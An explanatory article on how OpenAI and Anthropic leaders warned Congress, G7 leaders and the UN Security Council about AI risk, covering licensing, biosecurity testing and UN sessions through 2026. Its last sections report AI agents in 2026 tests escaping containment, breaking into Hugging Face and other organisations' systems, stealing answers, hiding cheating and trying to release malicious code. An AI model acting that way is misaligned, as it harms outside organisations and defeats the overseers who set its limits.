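# Warnings about AI risk from OpenAI and Anthropic leaders to Congress, governments and the UN

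## How do AI company leaders warn governments?

Since 2023, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have told the US Congress, heads of government and the United Nations Security Council that the artificial intelligence (AI) systems their companies build could cause grave harm. The harms they name include AI helping people make biological weapons and humans losing control of the systems. Both companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they sell access to those models.

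OpenAI was founded in 2015 and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive, previously ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, that investors' profits were legally capped, and that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company. OpenAI dropped the profit cap when it restructured in October 2025.

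In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The founders included Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Jack Clark, who has often represented it before governments. Several founders had worked on GPT-3, an early large language model, and on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data.

OpenAI and Anthropic leaders warn officials mainly through congressional hearings, closed briefings and UN Security Council sessions. These channels differ in who picks the speaker, what record is kept and who can challenge a claim.

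### Congressional hearings

Witnesses can testify to a congressional committee only if it invites them. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026) describes the process. Staff identify and often interview candidates, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter. Minority-party senators can demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, but the parties usually agree on the list informally. A committee can subpoena someone who declines. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite witnesses from only one side, and they sometimes include a celebrity to attract press coverage.

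The witness first files written testimony, which Senate committees normally require at least a day before the hearing. At the hearing, the witness summarises it aloud. Senators then ask questions, often drafted by their staff, and often have five minutes each. They may send further questions in writing afterwards. The committee must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026).

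Altman's first appearance, on 16 May 2023, is recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), which runs past page 1,480. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI methods, so an expert sceptic could answer him in the same session. The committee also printed Altman's replies to written questions from four senators, along with letters from outside groups and from Stability AI, another AI developer.

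Altman testified under oath, as is customary at the Judiciary Committee. Most committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings on legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes two laws that can apply to false statements to Congress, each ordinarily with a maximum sentence of five years. A sworn witness commits perjury by wilfully stating something material that he or she does not believe. The general false-statements law, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, does not require an oath, but in Congress it applies only to administrative matters and to investigations and reviews by a committee or other congressional body.

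Both laws apply only to knowing falsehoods, and a misleading answer that is literally true is not perjury. They therefore offer little protection against exaggerated forecasts, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a witness who predicted a catastrophe did not believe the prediction. A claim about which tests a company ran, or what the results were, carries much more legal risk.

### Closed briefings

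Companies brief officials in closed meetings, which leave no public record. Either side may suggest a meeting, but the officials decide whom to admit. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other technology executives went to the White House earlier in the month of his Senate testimony. That September, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted Altman, other executives and senators at a forum closed to the press and public.

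Senate rules require committees to keep a transcript or recording of even their closed meetings, unless a majority of the committee votes otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees do not have to post the records of closed meetings online. The recording rule does not cover a private conversation in a senator's office.

Only the people at a briefing can challenge what a company says there, and they may have no independent expert with them. The criminal law on false statements is broader for briefings at the White House or a federal agency than for testimony to Congress, because section 1001 applies generally within the executive branch. Without a transcript, though, it would be hard to prove what the speaker said.

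### The UN Security Council

Under rule 39 of its rules of procedure, the Security Council may invite people "whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information. The country holding the Council's monthly presidency proposes these speakers, and the other members usually agree without a vote. If a member objects, the invitation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, as Sievers and Daws (2020) explain in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*. They describe an October 2020 meeting on Syria, for which Russia, then president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog. Only three members voted for him, and the Russian representative then read out his remarks as part of Russia's own statement.

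In practice, a company leader mostly needs the support of the presiding government to speak at the Security Council. Britain arranged the Council's first formal meeting on AI for its presidency in July 2023. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed Clark as a speaker, along with the UN secretary-general and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United States held a second formal meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea held another in September 2025.

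Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. A French official had named four speakers the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The other two were Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, and Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face.

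Speakers invited to brief the UN have no vote, and their briefings are not binding. Member states make statements after them, as the UN summary of the 2025 session shows. A state or another guest can contradict a company's claim, but nobody there can compel the company to answer, whereas a Senate committee could issue a subpoena. Speakers take no oath, and section 1001, the US law against false statements, covers only matters within the jurisdiction of the US government. The UN keeps official records of open meetings, so outsiders can later check what was said.

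### The main appearances, 2023 to 2026

Some warnings come at meetings that are only partly public. On 17 June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies for a working lunch in Évian, France, where reporters heard some of the remarks. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) described the message as a collective warning that companies should not govern AI systems alone. The executives also had business with the governments they were addressing. The previous Friday, a US government directive had forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV.

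The table gives the main theme of each appearance. The themes for the two 2026 events come from an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2023 | Altman and other chief executives | White House (closed) | Risks of new AI products |
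| 16 May 2023 | Altman | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Licensing of the most capable models |
| 18 July 2023 | Clark | UN Security Council | Government capacity to test AI |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Biological weapons |
| 13 September 2023 | Altman and other executives | Senate AI Insight Forum (closed) | Whether and how to regulate AI |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman | Senate Commerce Committee | Competition with China |
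| 25 June 2025 | Clark | House committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Chip export controls and national security testing |
| 17 December 2025 | Logan Graham, Anthropic | House Homeland Security subcommittees | Cyberattacks using AI |
| 17 June 2026 | Altman and Amodei | G7 leaders (partly open) | An international forum on AI safeguards |
| 23 September 2026 | Altman and Amodei | UN Security Council | Common standards; a ban on using AI for biological weapons |

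### Why build a technology and warn about it?

Anthropic gave its reasons for concern in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two months before the first Senate hearing. Computing power for the largest models was growing quickly, and the company put the chance that it would develop broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably. Anthropic was concerned about later models, as it did not think those of early 2023 posed an imminent danger.

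Anthropic argued that a safety-minded organisation had to build large models itself, because some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Using another company's model through an ordinary commercial interface would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and examine its internal workings.

Anthropic wrote that in the worst case, if advanced AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, its job would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can channel collective effort" towards preventing dangerous systems. It expected that only work with large models could produce compelling evidence.

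In the essay, Anthropic claimed that frontier work yields evidence and said it wanted to give policymakers research they could use. People often summarise this position as building in order to be heard, but Anthropic did not write that owning a frontier model would make policymakers listen to it. That is an inference, though a natural one, since a warning is useless if nobody in power listens.

OpenAI came closer to saying outright that its products help create an audience for its warnings. In his written testimony, Altman defended "iterative deployment", the gradual release of more capable systems, arguing in part that people and institutions need time to adjust. He added that using the products first-hand had drawn people into the debate about AI more effectively than would otherwise have happened.

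The May 2023 hearing gives this some support. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that it could not have taken place a year earlier, before the technology had entered public consciousness. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, told Altman that the senators wanted him there because he had drawn attention to "the pitfalls as well as the promise", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. Altman's fame came from the product, but Blumenthal's stated reason was the warning. People could also be heard without having built a frontier model, since Marcus testified at the same hearing and Bengio was first on the list of speakers at the Security Council in 2026.

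A stronger argument for inviting AI companies is that they know more about their systems than governments do. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, the published text of his 2023 speech to the Council, Clark said that private companies had the computers, data and money to develop these systems. Because no good standards existed for testing them, companies also had "an information advantage when dealing with governments". Clark presented this as a problem for governments to fix by investing in their own tests, but until they do, it is also a reason to hear from the companies.

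People can reasonably disagree about how much of that knowledge requires a company to build the model. Before releasing GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, OpenAI let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, run a preliminary test of whether the model could act autonomously. If outsiders can get deep enough access, governments could obtain much of the evidence without another frontier lab. Anthropic answers that ordinary access is too shallow. That was a reasonable description in 2023, but the depth of access depends on what labs choose to allow.

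Anthropic acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said that it had finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held back from releasing models until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Critics doubt that such restraint can last. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it doesn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He also found nothing on how the company would relate to governments. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes another critic's accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, and then did.

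The case for building AI while warning about it therefore depends on whether the evidence and influence a lab gains outweigh the acceleration it causes. Anthropic's essay does not estimate the gains or the acceleration.

### Belief and rules

These leaders' companies build the systems they warn about. That could have affected how much officials believed them and, separately, which rules the leaders proposed or governments adopted.

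Even if a senator is convinced that Amodei is sincere and well informed, a licensing rule, under which a company needs a government permit to build or release a model above some threshold, might cost a small competitor far more, relative to its income, than it costs Anthropic. A senator who thinks Altman is exaggerating to advertise his product may still have staff who borrow OpenAI's definition of a dangerous model because they lack technical expertise. Officials can also believe a warning completely and pass no law.

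Whether officials believed the warnings can be judged from what they said and did afterward, and from how they treated experts such as Marcus and Bengio, who had no frontier model to sell. Judging the proposed rules requires reading their text and working out who would have borne the costs. Clark told the Security Council that without better public testing the world risked regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry. He could be right about that risk even though he worked for a company that would benefit from such capture.

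## What did Altman and Amodei tell the Senate in 2023?

Altman and Amodei both testified in 2023 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 16 May, Altman described the dangers of AI in general terms and proposed a fairly detailed licensing system. On 25 July, Amodei made a forecast about biological weapons that included a time frame and was based on research at his own company.

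### Altman's worst fear

In his opening statement, Altman said that the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far vastly outweighed the risks, but that governments would need to intervene as models became more powerful. Of the near-term harms he discussed, he seemed most worried about manipulation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he told Hawley that one of his greatest concerns was models that persuade people one to one and feed them disinformation, with a national election due the next year. He expected people to adapt, as they had learned to distrust edited photographs, but thought the change brought by AI would be much bigger.

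Altman also said GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs, though he believed better ones would replace them. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, Altman said it could, but that this should not be allowed.

Marcus covered manipulation in more detail, citing a paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. He also complained that only OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4, so outsiders could not study its biases properly.

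Blumenthal opened the questioning by reading out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs, which he called his own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was. Altman gave a long answer about jobs. Marcus later said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

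In response to Blumenthal, Altman said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways. He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

That claim is hard to test because Altman gave no mechanism, probability or date. When the Senate asked, he neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier remark about humanity's existence. Two weeks later, he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

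Altman became more specific when senators asked about rules. He said regulators should test, for example, whether a model could copy itself onto outside computers or help create new biological agents. He did not predict when models with either ability would appear.

Near the end, Altman said the hearing had mostly dealt with current risks and asked for more attention to future systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away. Marcus, who was sitting next to him, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Marcus had spent much of the morning criticising AI companies, so his remark is some evidence that Altman meant what he said, though not that Altman was right.

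### The licensing proposal

In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing for models above some level of capability. He supported licensing more firmly when senators questioned him. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that could issue licences and take them away, and Altman agreed.

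Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman's answer had three parts:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could revoke the licence and would make sure that developers complied with safety standards.
2. The standards would centre on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. One example was whether it could replicate itself and escape from its developer's computers.
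3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the only judge.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way would be to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, though regulators would have to change it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create novel biological agents.

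Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme he was asking for was "not for what these models are capable of today", so by his account GPT-4 would not yet have needed a license. He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

Altman's first example of a threshold, a model's ability to influence beliefs, fits badly with this. He had already told Hawley that he worried about these models' ability to manipulate people, so a rule using that threshold might well have covered products already on sale. He was improvising at Ossoff's request and had asked to send a more considered answer, so it would be unfair to treat the example as a draft law, but it shows how much depended on details he had not settled.

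Marcus agreed with Altman that there should be an agency and that developers should need a licence. But he wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, before a company released a product to about 100 million people. The company would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and a monitoring agency could recall the product later. A trigger based on audience size would cover a weak but very popular chatbot, which Altman's capability threshold might miss. Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones.

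Altman did not want a general pause in development. Hawley asked him about an open letter, which Marcus had signed, calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said safety standards and audits mattered more than a pause of fixed length. He testified under oath that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not then training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months.

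Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested giving people harmed by AI a clear federal right to sue. Altman seemed surprised and asked whether they couldn't sue already, then said that clearer laws would be good. He had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

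### Smaller companies and Altman's equity

Altman himself raised the main objection to licensing when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. He said it could slow American companies and let China or another country move ahead, and could impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, while start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers kept room to work. He added that these smaller groups would still need to follow some rules, because a smaller model could also cause great harm.

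Marcus said he fully agreed and added regulatory capture to the list. He warned that the government might appear to act while doing little except "keep out the little players". Whether Altman's threshold would have spared small companies would have depended on where the government set it and how quickly cheaper models reached it.

Altman was less worried about concentration in the industry. He told Senator Cory Booker that relatively few companies would have the resources to train the most advanced models. He saw dangers in this, but also the benefit that regulators would have fewer companies to watch. He argued that OpenAI was spreading the technology by letting other businesses build products on its models. That is true, but those businesses are OpenAI's customers, and their success does not create competition in training models. Marcus said it scared him to think of a few companies shaping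 people's beliefs with systems trained on undisclosed data.

Right after Altman's three-part answer, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run the agency he had described. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and he offered to recommend other people. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no, explaining that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

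OpenAI later stated on its website that Altman had no direct equity in the company but had an indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment in it. In December 2024, Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had also once had a stake through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. An investor in a fund does not personally own shares in the companies it backs, so his answer to Kennedy may have been literally true. But it was incomplete and left senators with the impression that he had no financial interest in OpenAI.

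Control of the company matters as well as personal holdings. Marcus told Booker that Altman's values had become clear during the hearing, but other people could buy a company like OpenAI and do what they liked with it.

In July, Amodei faced questions about his company's investors, but no senator asked what he himself owned. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Hawley asked how large Google's stake in Anthropic was. Amodei did not remember exactly and guessed "low double digits". He agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct. He said Google had no board seats and the relationship was mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

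### Amodei's three kinds of risk

Amodei appeared with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The previous Friday, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, divided the risks by when he expected them:

- **Short-term risks** already existed or were about to. They included bias, factual errors, misinformation, and harm to privacy and copyright.
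- **Medium-term risks** would arrive in two to three years, as models became much better at science and engineering. People could then misuse them to cause destruction on a large scale, especially through biology. The balance of power between countries might also change.
- **Long-term risks** would come from systems that act with growing independence and become difficult to control. At the extreme, a powerful enough system without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole.

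Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. He wrote that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction, but he believed they were "at least potentially real". Because they were abstract and distant, he thought governments might best prepare for them by working on the more immediate risks. Altman had tied his licensing scheme to the arrival of AGI, whereas Amodei wanted rules in place in time for a danger he expected before then.

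Amodei based his timetable on the pace of progress in AI. He wrote that the power of an AI system can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these estimates imply that power grows by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year, or roughly 30 to 8,000 over two to three years.

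Even the low end would be very fast growth. But the calculation measures what goes into a model, so it cannot show when a model will master a particular step in making a weapon. Amodei needed evidence about biology to predict that.

### The biosecurity study

Over the previous six months, Anthropic had worked with what Amodei called "world-class biosecurity experts" to study whether large language models could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public from attacks. The researchers found that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

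Amodei said he was describing the findings at "a very coarse level of detail". He did not give the number of experts, the questions they asked or how they scored the answers. He also did not report a comparison between people who used a model and people who had only ordinary tools, which is needed to measure uplift. He offered senators a more detailed private briefing and wrote that the officials and private researchers Anthropic had already briefed all "found our results disquieting".

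Keeping the dangerous steps secret makes sense because a list of them could help an attacker. That reason applies less strongly to the number of experts and the scoring method. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether the study was strong evidence or a set of worrying examples.

Blumenthal said Amodei had told him of another company that used graduate students for the same kind of testing, and asked whether the law should require testers to have certain qualifications. Amodei declined to criticise other companies. He said the key in biology had been to use world experts and to "zero in on a few things", and he agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. He also warned that a test can seem reliable and later turn out not to be, so any legal standard would have to change as the science improved.

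After the study, Anthropic trained its models to be less likely to answer dangerous biology questions, and it built systems to detect and stop users who broke its rules. It was also trying out a way to share such findings with other AI companies. Amodei worried that safeguards at a few responsible companies would not be enough, because an attacker could build a model, steal one or adapt a powerful open-source one.

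### How the forecast changed between paper and speech

Amodei's central prediction was that within two to three years, AI models might be able to fill in all the missing pieces of biological weapons production. He said a "straightforward extrapolation" from existing systems suggested a substantial risk of this. His written and spoken versions of the prediction differed in several ways.

| Subject | Written testimony | Spoken testimony |
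|---|---|---|
| Condition on the forecast | Applies "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | No condition in the opening statement |
| Strength of the forecast | A "substantial risk" | "Substantial risk" in the opening statement; "likely to come" in a later answer |
| Consequence | More people could have the technical capability for a large-scale attack | Many more people could carry out such attacks |
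| Effect of strict testing on AI progress | Possibly a substantial slowdown, which "may be a necessary outcome" | Not mentioned |
| Who should oversee testing | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A new agency or existing ones |

The most important difference is that Amodei left the condition out of his opening statement. The written forecast applied only if there were not enough safeguards, so it would not be proved wrong if companies added safeguards and no attack took place. A listener who heard only the opening statement would have taken it as a plainer prediction of danger. Amodei brought the condition back later, when Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations. He said that he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and that without restraints by then "we're going to have a really bad time". This answer also widened the range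 of dates, which had run from July 2025 to July 2026 in the written forecast.

Spoken remarks tend to be looser, and an opening statement has to be short. Amodei hid nothing from the committee, since his written testimony is printed in the hearing record. But the warning became stronger as people repeated it. Blumenthal had read the written testimony when he said in his opening remarks that witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter. He left out the condition and the third year.

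Blumenthal later said the witnesses all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. None of them had said this in their opening statements. Amodei replied that the risks from truly autonomous models were probably more than two to three years off, though perhaps not by much. Bengio said it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

Amodei wrote that rules might have to slow AI development substantially, but he left this out of his spoken remarks, so senators who only listened to him did not hear it. The omission matters because his company earned its money from AI models, and a warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interest is more persuasive than a call for rules that would not hurt his business.

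In his spoken testimony, Amodei also left out most of his explanation of why Anthropic built AI. In the written version, he repeated the company's argument that safety work needs powerful models, and wrote that being at the frontier let Anthropic "see ahead and warn about risks". He added that the benefits could be profound, and that if American companies stopped building AI, they would hand the technology to adversaries. At the hearing, he said only that he would not have founded the company if he did not believe the benefits could outweigh the risks.

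### Amodei's recommendations

Amodei first asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, meaning the machines that make chips, the chips and the finished models. He said companies such as Anthropic should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards because thieves could copy a finished model. Hawley asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Amodei thought moving production to the United States might take five to seven years, and he expected the biological danger to arrive sooner.

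Amodei then proposed requiring developers to test new models at regular points during training and again before release. They could not release a model that failed. The first tests would cover national security threats, and later ones could cover bias, privacy, child safety and a model's ability to escape human control. Outside experts and government specialists would do some of the testing. Amodei also agreed with Blumenthal that there should be a way to recall a model if it passed the tests and then proved dangerous.

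Altman and Amodei both wanted tests before release, but Altman would also have required a licence for development. Amodei was less clear about which models his rules would cover. He recommended testing "new and more powerful models", then wrote that legislation could require the tests for "all models". Testing all models could put a much greater burden on small developers.

Amodei's last recommendation was to fund better measurement of AI risks. He admitted that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely. He told Blumenthal that regulation would "all be a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risks. He wanted more funding for NIST and for the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public programme that could fund research independent of companies.

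This exposes a weakness in both chief executives' testing proposals. Requiring a model to pass a test protects people only if the test can detect the danger. Amodei proposed improving the science of testing while putting the rules in place, because he did not think there was time to do one after the other.

### What the academics could say as well

Bengio and Russell made most of the same general warnings, though neither ran a company selling frontier models. Bengio said systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him and many other researchers. He now thought AI might reach human-level intelligence within a few years or decades, and the possibility of five years especially worried him. Russell explained that researchers did not understand how large language models worked inside or what goals they might have absorbed from human writing.

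People outside the AI companies also worried about biological weapons. Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research organisation, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony that March. At the July hearing, Bengio warned that more capable open-source models could help attackers who lacked expertise in biological weapons or cybersecurity.

Anthropic added an account of how actual models performed when experts tried to use them for harm, and of what the company then changed. At the time, only a developer or someone it had given access could easily have run such tests on a model without its usual safeguards. But the biological expertise came from outside the company, so a government laboratory with the same access could in principle have done the study. Amodei wrote that it would be natural for governments and other third parties to take the lead in such work.

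As an example of how hard it can be for outsiders to get access, Russell said he had spent three years negotiating with a large social media platform over data for research, only for the company to withdraw at the end. An official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development told him he was about the tenth person with the same story.

The academics were also more willing than Amodei to demand particular institutions and penalties. Both said the United States needed a new agency, while Amodei was neutral about that. Bengio wanted developers to be licensed and society to spend as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable. He thought nonprofit organisations should develop defences against rogue AI, so that the profit motive did not interfere.

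Russell told Senator Marsha Blackburn that the industry was not mature enough to regulate itself. He proposed taking a model off the market if it broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until its developer could show that it would never do so again. A company that could not show this might go out of business, and he thought that risk would give developers a strong reason to understand their systems.

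In their spoken testimony, the two professors shared Amodei's general concern but presented no experiments of their own on how soon models could help someone make a biological weapon. The subcommittee therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own study, which the company described only in outline, for the most specific warning of either hearing.

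## What did company leaders tell the UN Security Council?

A week before Amodei described Anthropic's biosecurity study to the Senate, his co-founder Jack Clark spoke to the UN Security Council. Clark was more concerned with who builds AI and who can check it than with biological weapons, which he mentioned only as an example of misuse. He gave no test results. Altman and Amodei made much more serious claims when they addressed the Council in September 2026, after their companies' AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission.

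### Clark's argument in 2023

Clark began his speech of 18 July 2023 by describing how quickly AI was advancing. A decade earlier, the company DeepMind had published research on teaching an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong. By 2023, he said, developers were using the same techniques to build systems that beat human pilots in military simulations, stabilised the plasma in fusion reactors and designed the layout of computer chips. He expected these advances to continue, with companies in the lead.

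Clark then said that AI systems could threaten international security because they can be misused and are unpredictable. A system that helps people understand biology, for example, might also help them make a biological weapon. On unpredictability, he compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. Users might find dangerous uses that the developer had not foreseen, and a system might behave in harmful ways that nobody had noticed in the laboratory.

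Clark also worried about how few companies were building the technology. He asked the ambassadors to think of AI as a type of human labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He argued that a company gains political influence when it can sell a substitute for labour. In a preface to the published speech, he wrote that even if researchers fully solved safety, concentrated power could make societies so unstable that the solution might not matter much.

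Soldiers and emergency workers go through rigorous evaluation, and Clark asked why AI should be different. He said that without standards for testing frontier systems, governments would struggle to write rules that held companies to account. He asked governments to invest in better tests and warned them against starting with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by measurements.

Clark's main message was that governments could not leave AI development solely to companies and should make it a "shared endeavor across all parts of society", but his request for better public testing was much smaller. Testing would help governments understand the models better, but companies would still decide what to build and when. Clark did not explain how testing would lead to governments sharing in those decisions, and he proposed no treaty, UN agency or deadline.

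António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further than Clark at the same meeting (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He welcomed proposals for a UN body to monitor and govern AI, inspired by organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also pointed out that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", while Clark's speech did not mention human extinction.

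### The 2025 session, without company leaders

At the session South Korea held on 24 September 2025, the Council heard briefings from Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, but none from AI executives.

Bengio said that some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years if current trends continued, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He drew on the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and more than 100 independent experts help write. He described three risks from the report: concentration of power, malicious use and the loss of human control. He said that losing control could put all of humanity at risk, and that countries should plan for that even if the probability was small.

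Bengio wanted more research on safe AI and much more government oversight of companies. He also asked for technical ways to verify international agreements, because countries that do not trust each other will not rely on promises. Choi was mainly concerned about access, because a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. She urged governments to fund smaller models, shared computing power and datasets in more languages.

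The Council therefore did not need company leaders to tell it that some experts feared for humanity's survival, or to attract senior politicians. Several presidents and prime ministers spoke, though many were in New York anyway for the annual General Assembly.

Governments differed on what to do about AI. The US representative said his country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over it, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he thought endangered progress. China's vice foreign minister urged countries to reach a consensus on global governance. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said the world was about to be flooded with "super-powerful AI" and needed resilience. France's delegate stressed that AI should promote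 peace and the common good.

### Why France called the 2026 session

France held the Council presidency in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave his reasons for the meeting in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that serious accidents had happened that summer even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure.

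From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI models got around barriers meant to keep them off the internet during a test. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. According to Barrot, several versions of Claude entered one company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code using false identities.

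Barrot wrote that he had decided to summon Altman, Amodei and Delangue, although the Council could only invite them. Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

Bengio, who spoke first, cited the incidents to criticise the companies. He said they admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions". He said their agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed answers to hide their cheating, which would have been crimes if a person had done them. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it.

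Bengio also rejected the idea that competition forced the companies to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said, adding that they can.

### What Altman asked for

Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio but saw two main dangers: people could lose control of the future to AI, or AI could concentrate power in too few hands (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

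The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026) gives a longer account of the speech. Altman expected progress to speed up if companies automated more of AI development. He urged great caution about this because people might then be unable to follow what was happening or step in when needed. To show how fast models were improving, he said that OpenAI's could do only primary-school arithmetic three years earlier. He added that, by OpenAI's account, one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids, a few weeks before the meeting.

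Altman said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He said OpenAI had to reject such an outcome even if the company would benefit from it. He thought democratic governments should shape the most important decisions, and that labs in San Francisco should not make them alone.

Altman made several requests:

- National and international standards would measure what models can do, assess their risks and the adequacy of their safeguards, and preserve human oversight. Countries could then compare evidence and verify compliance.
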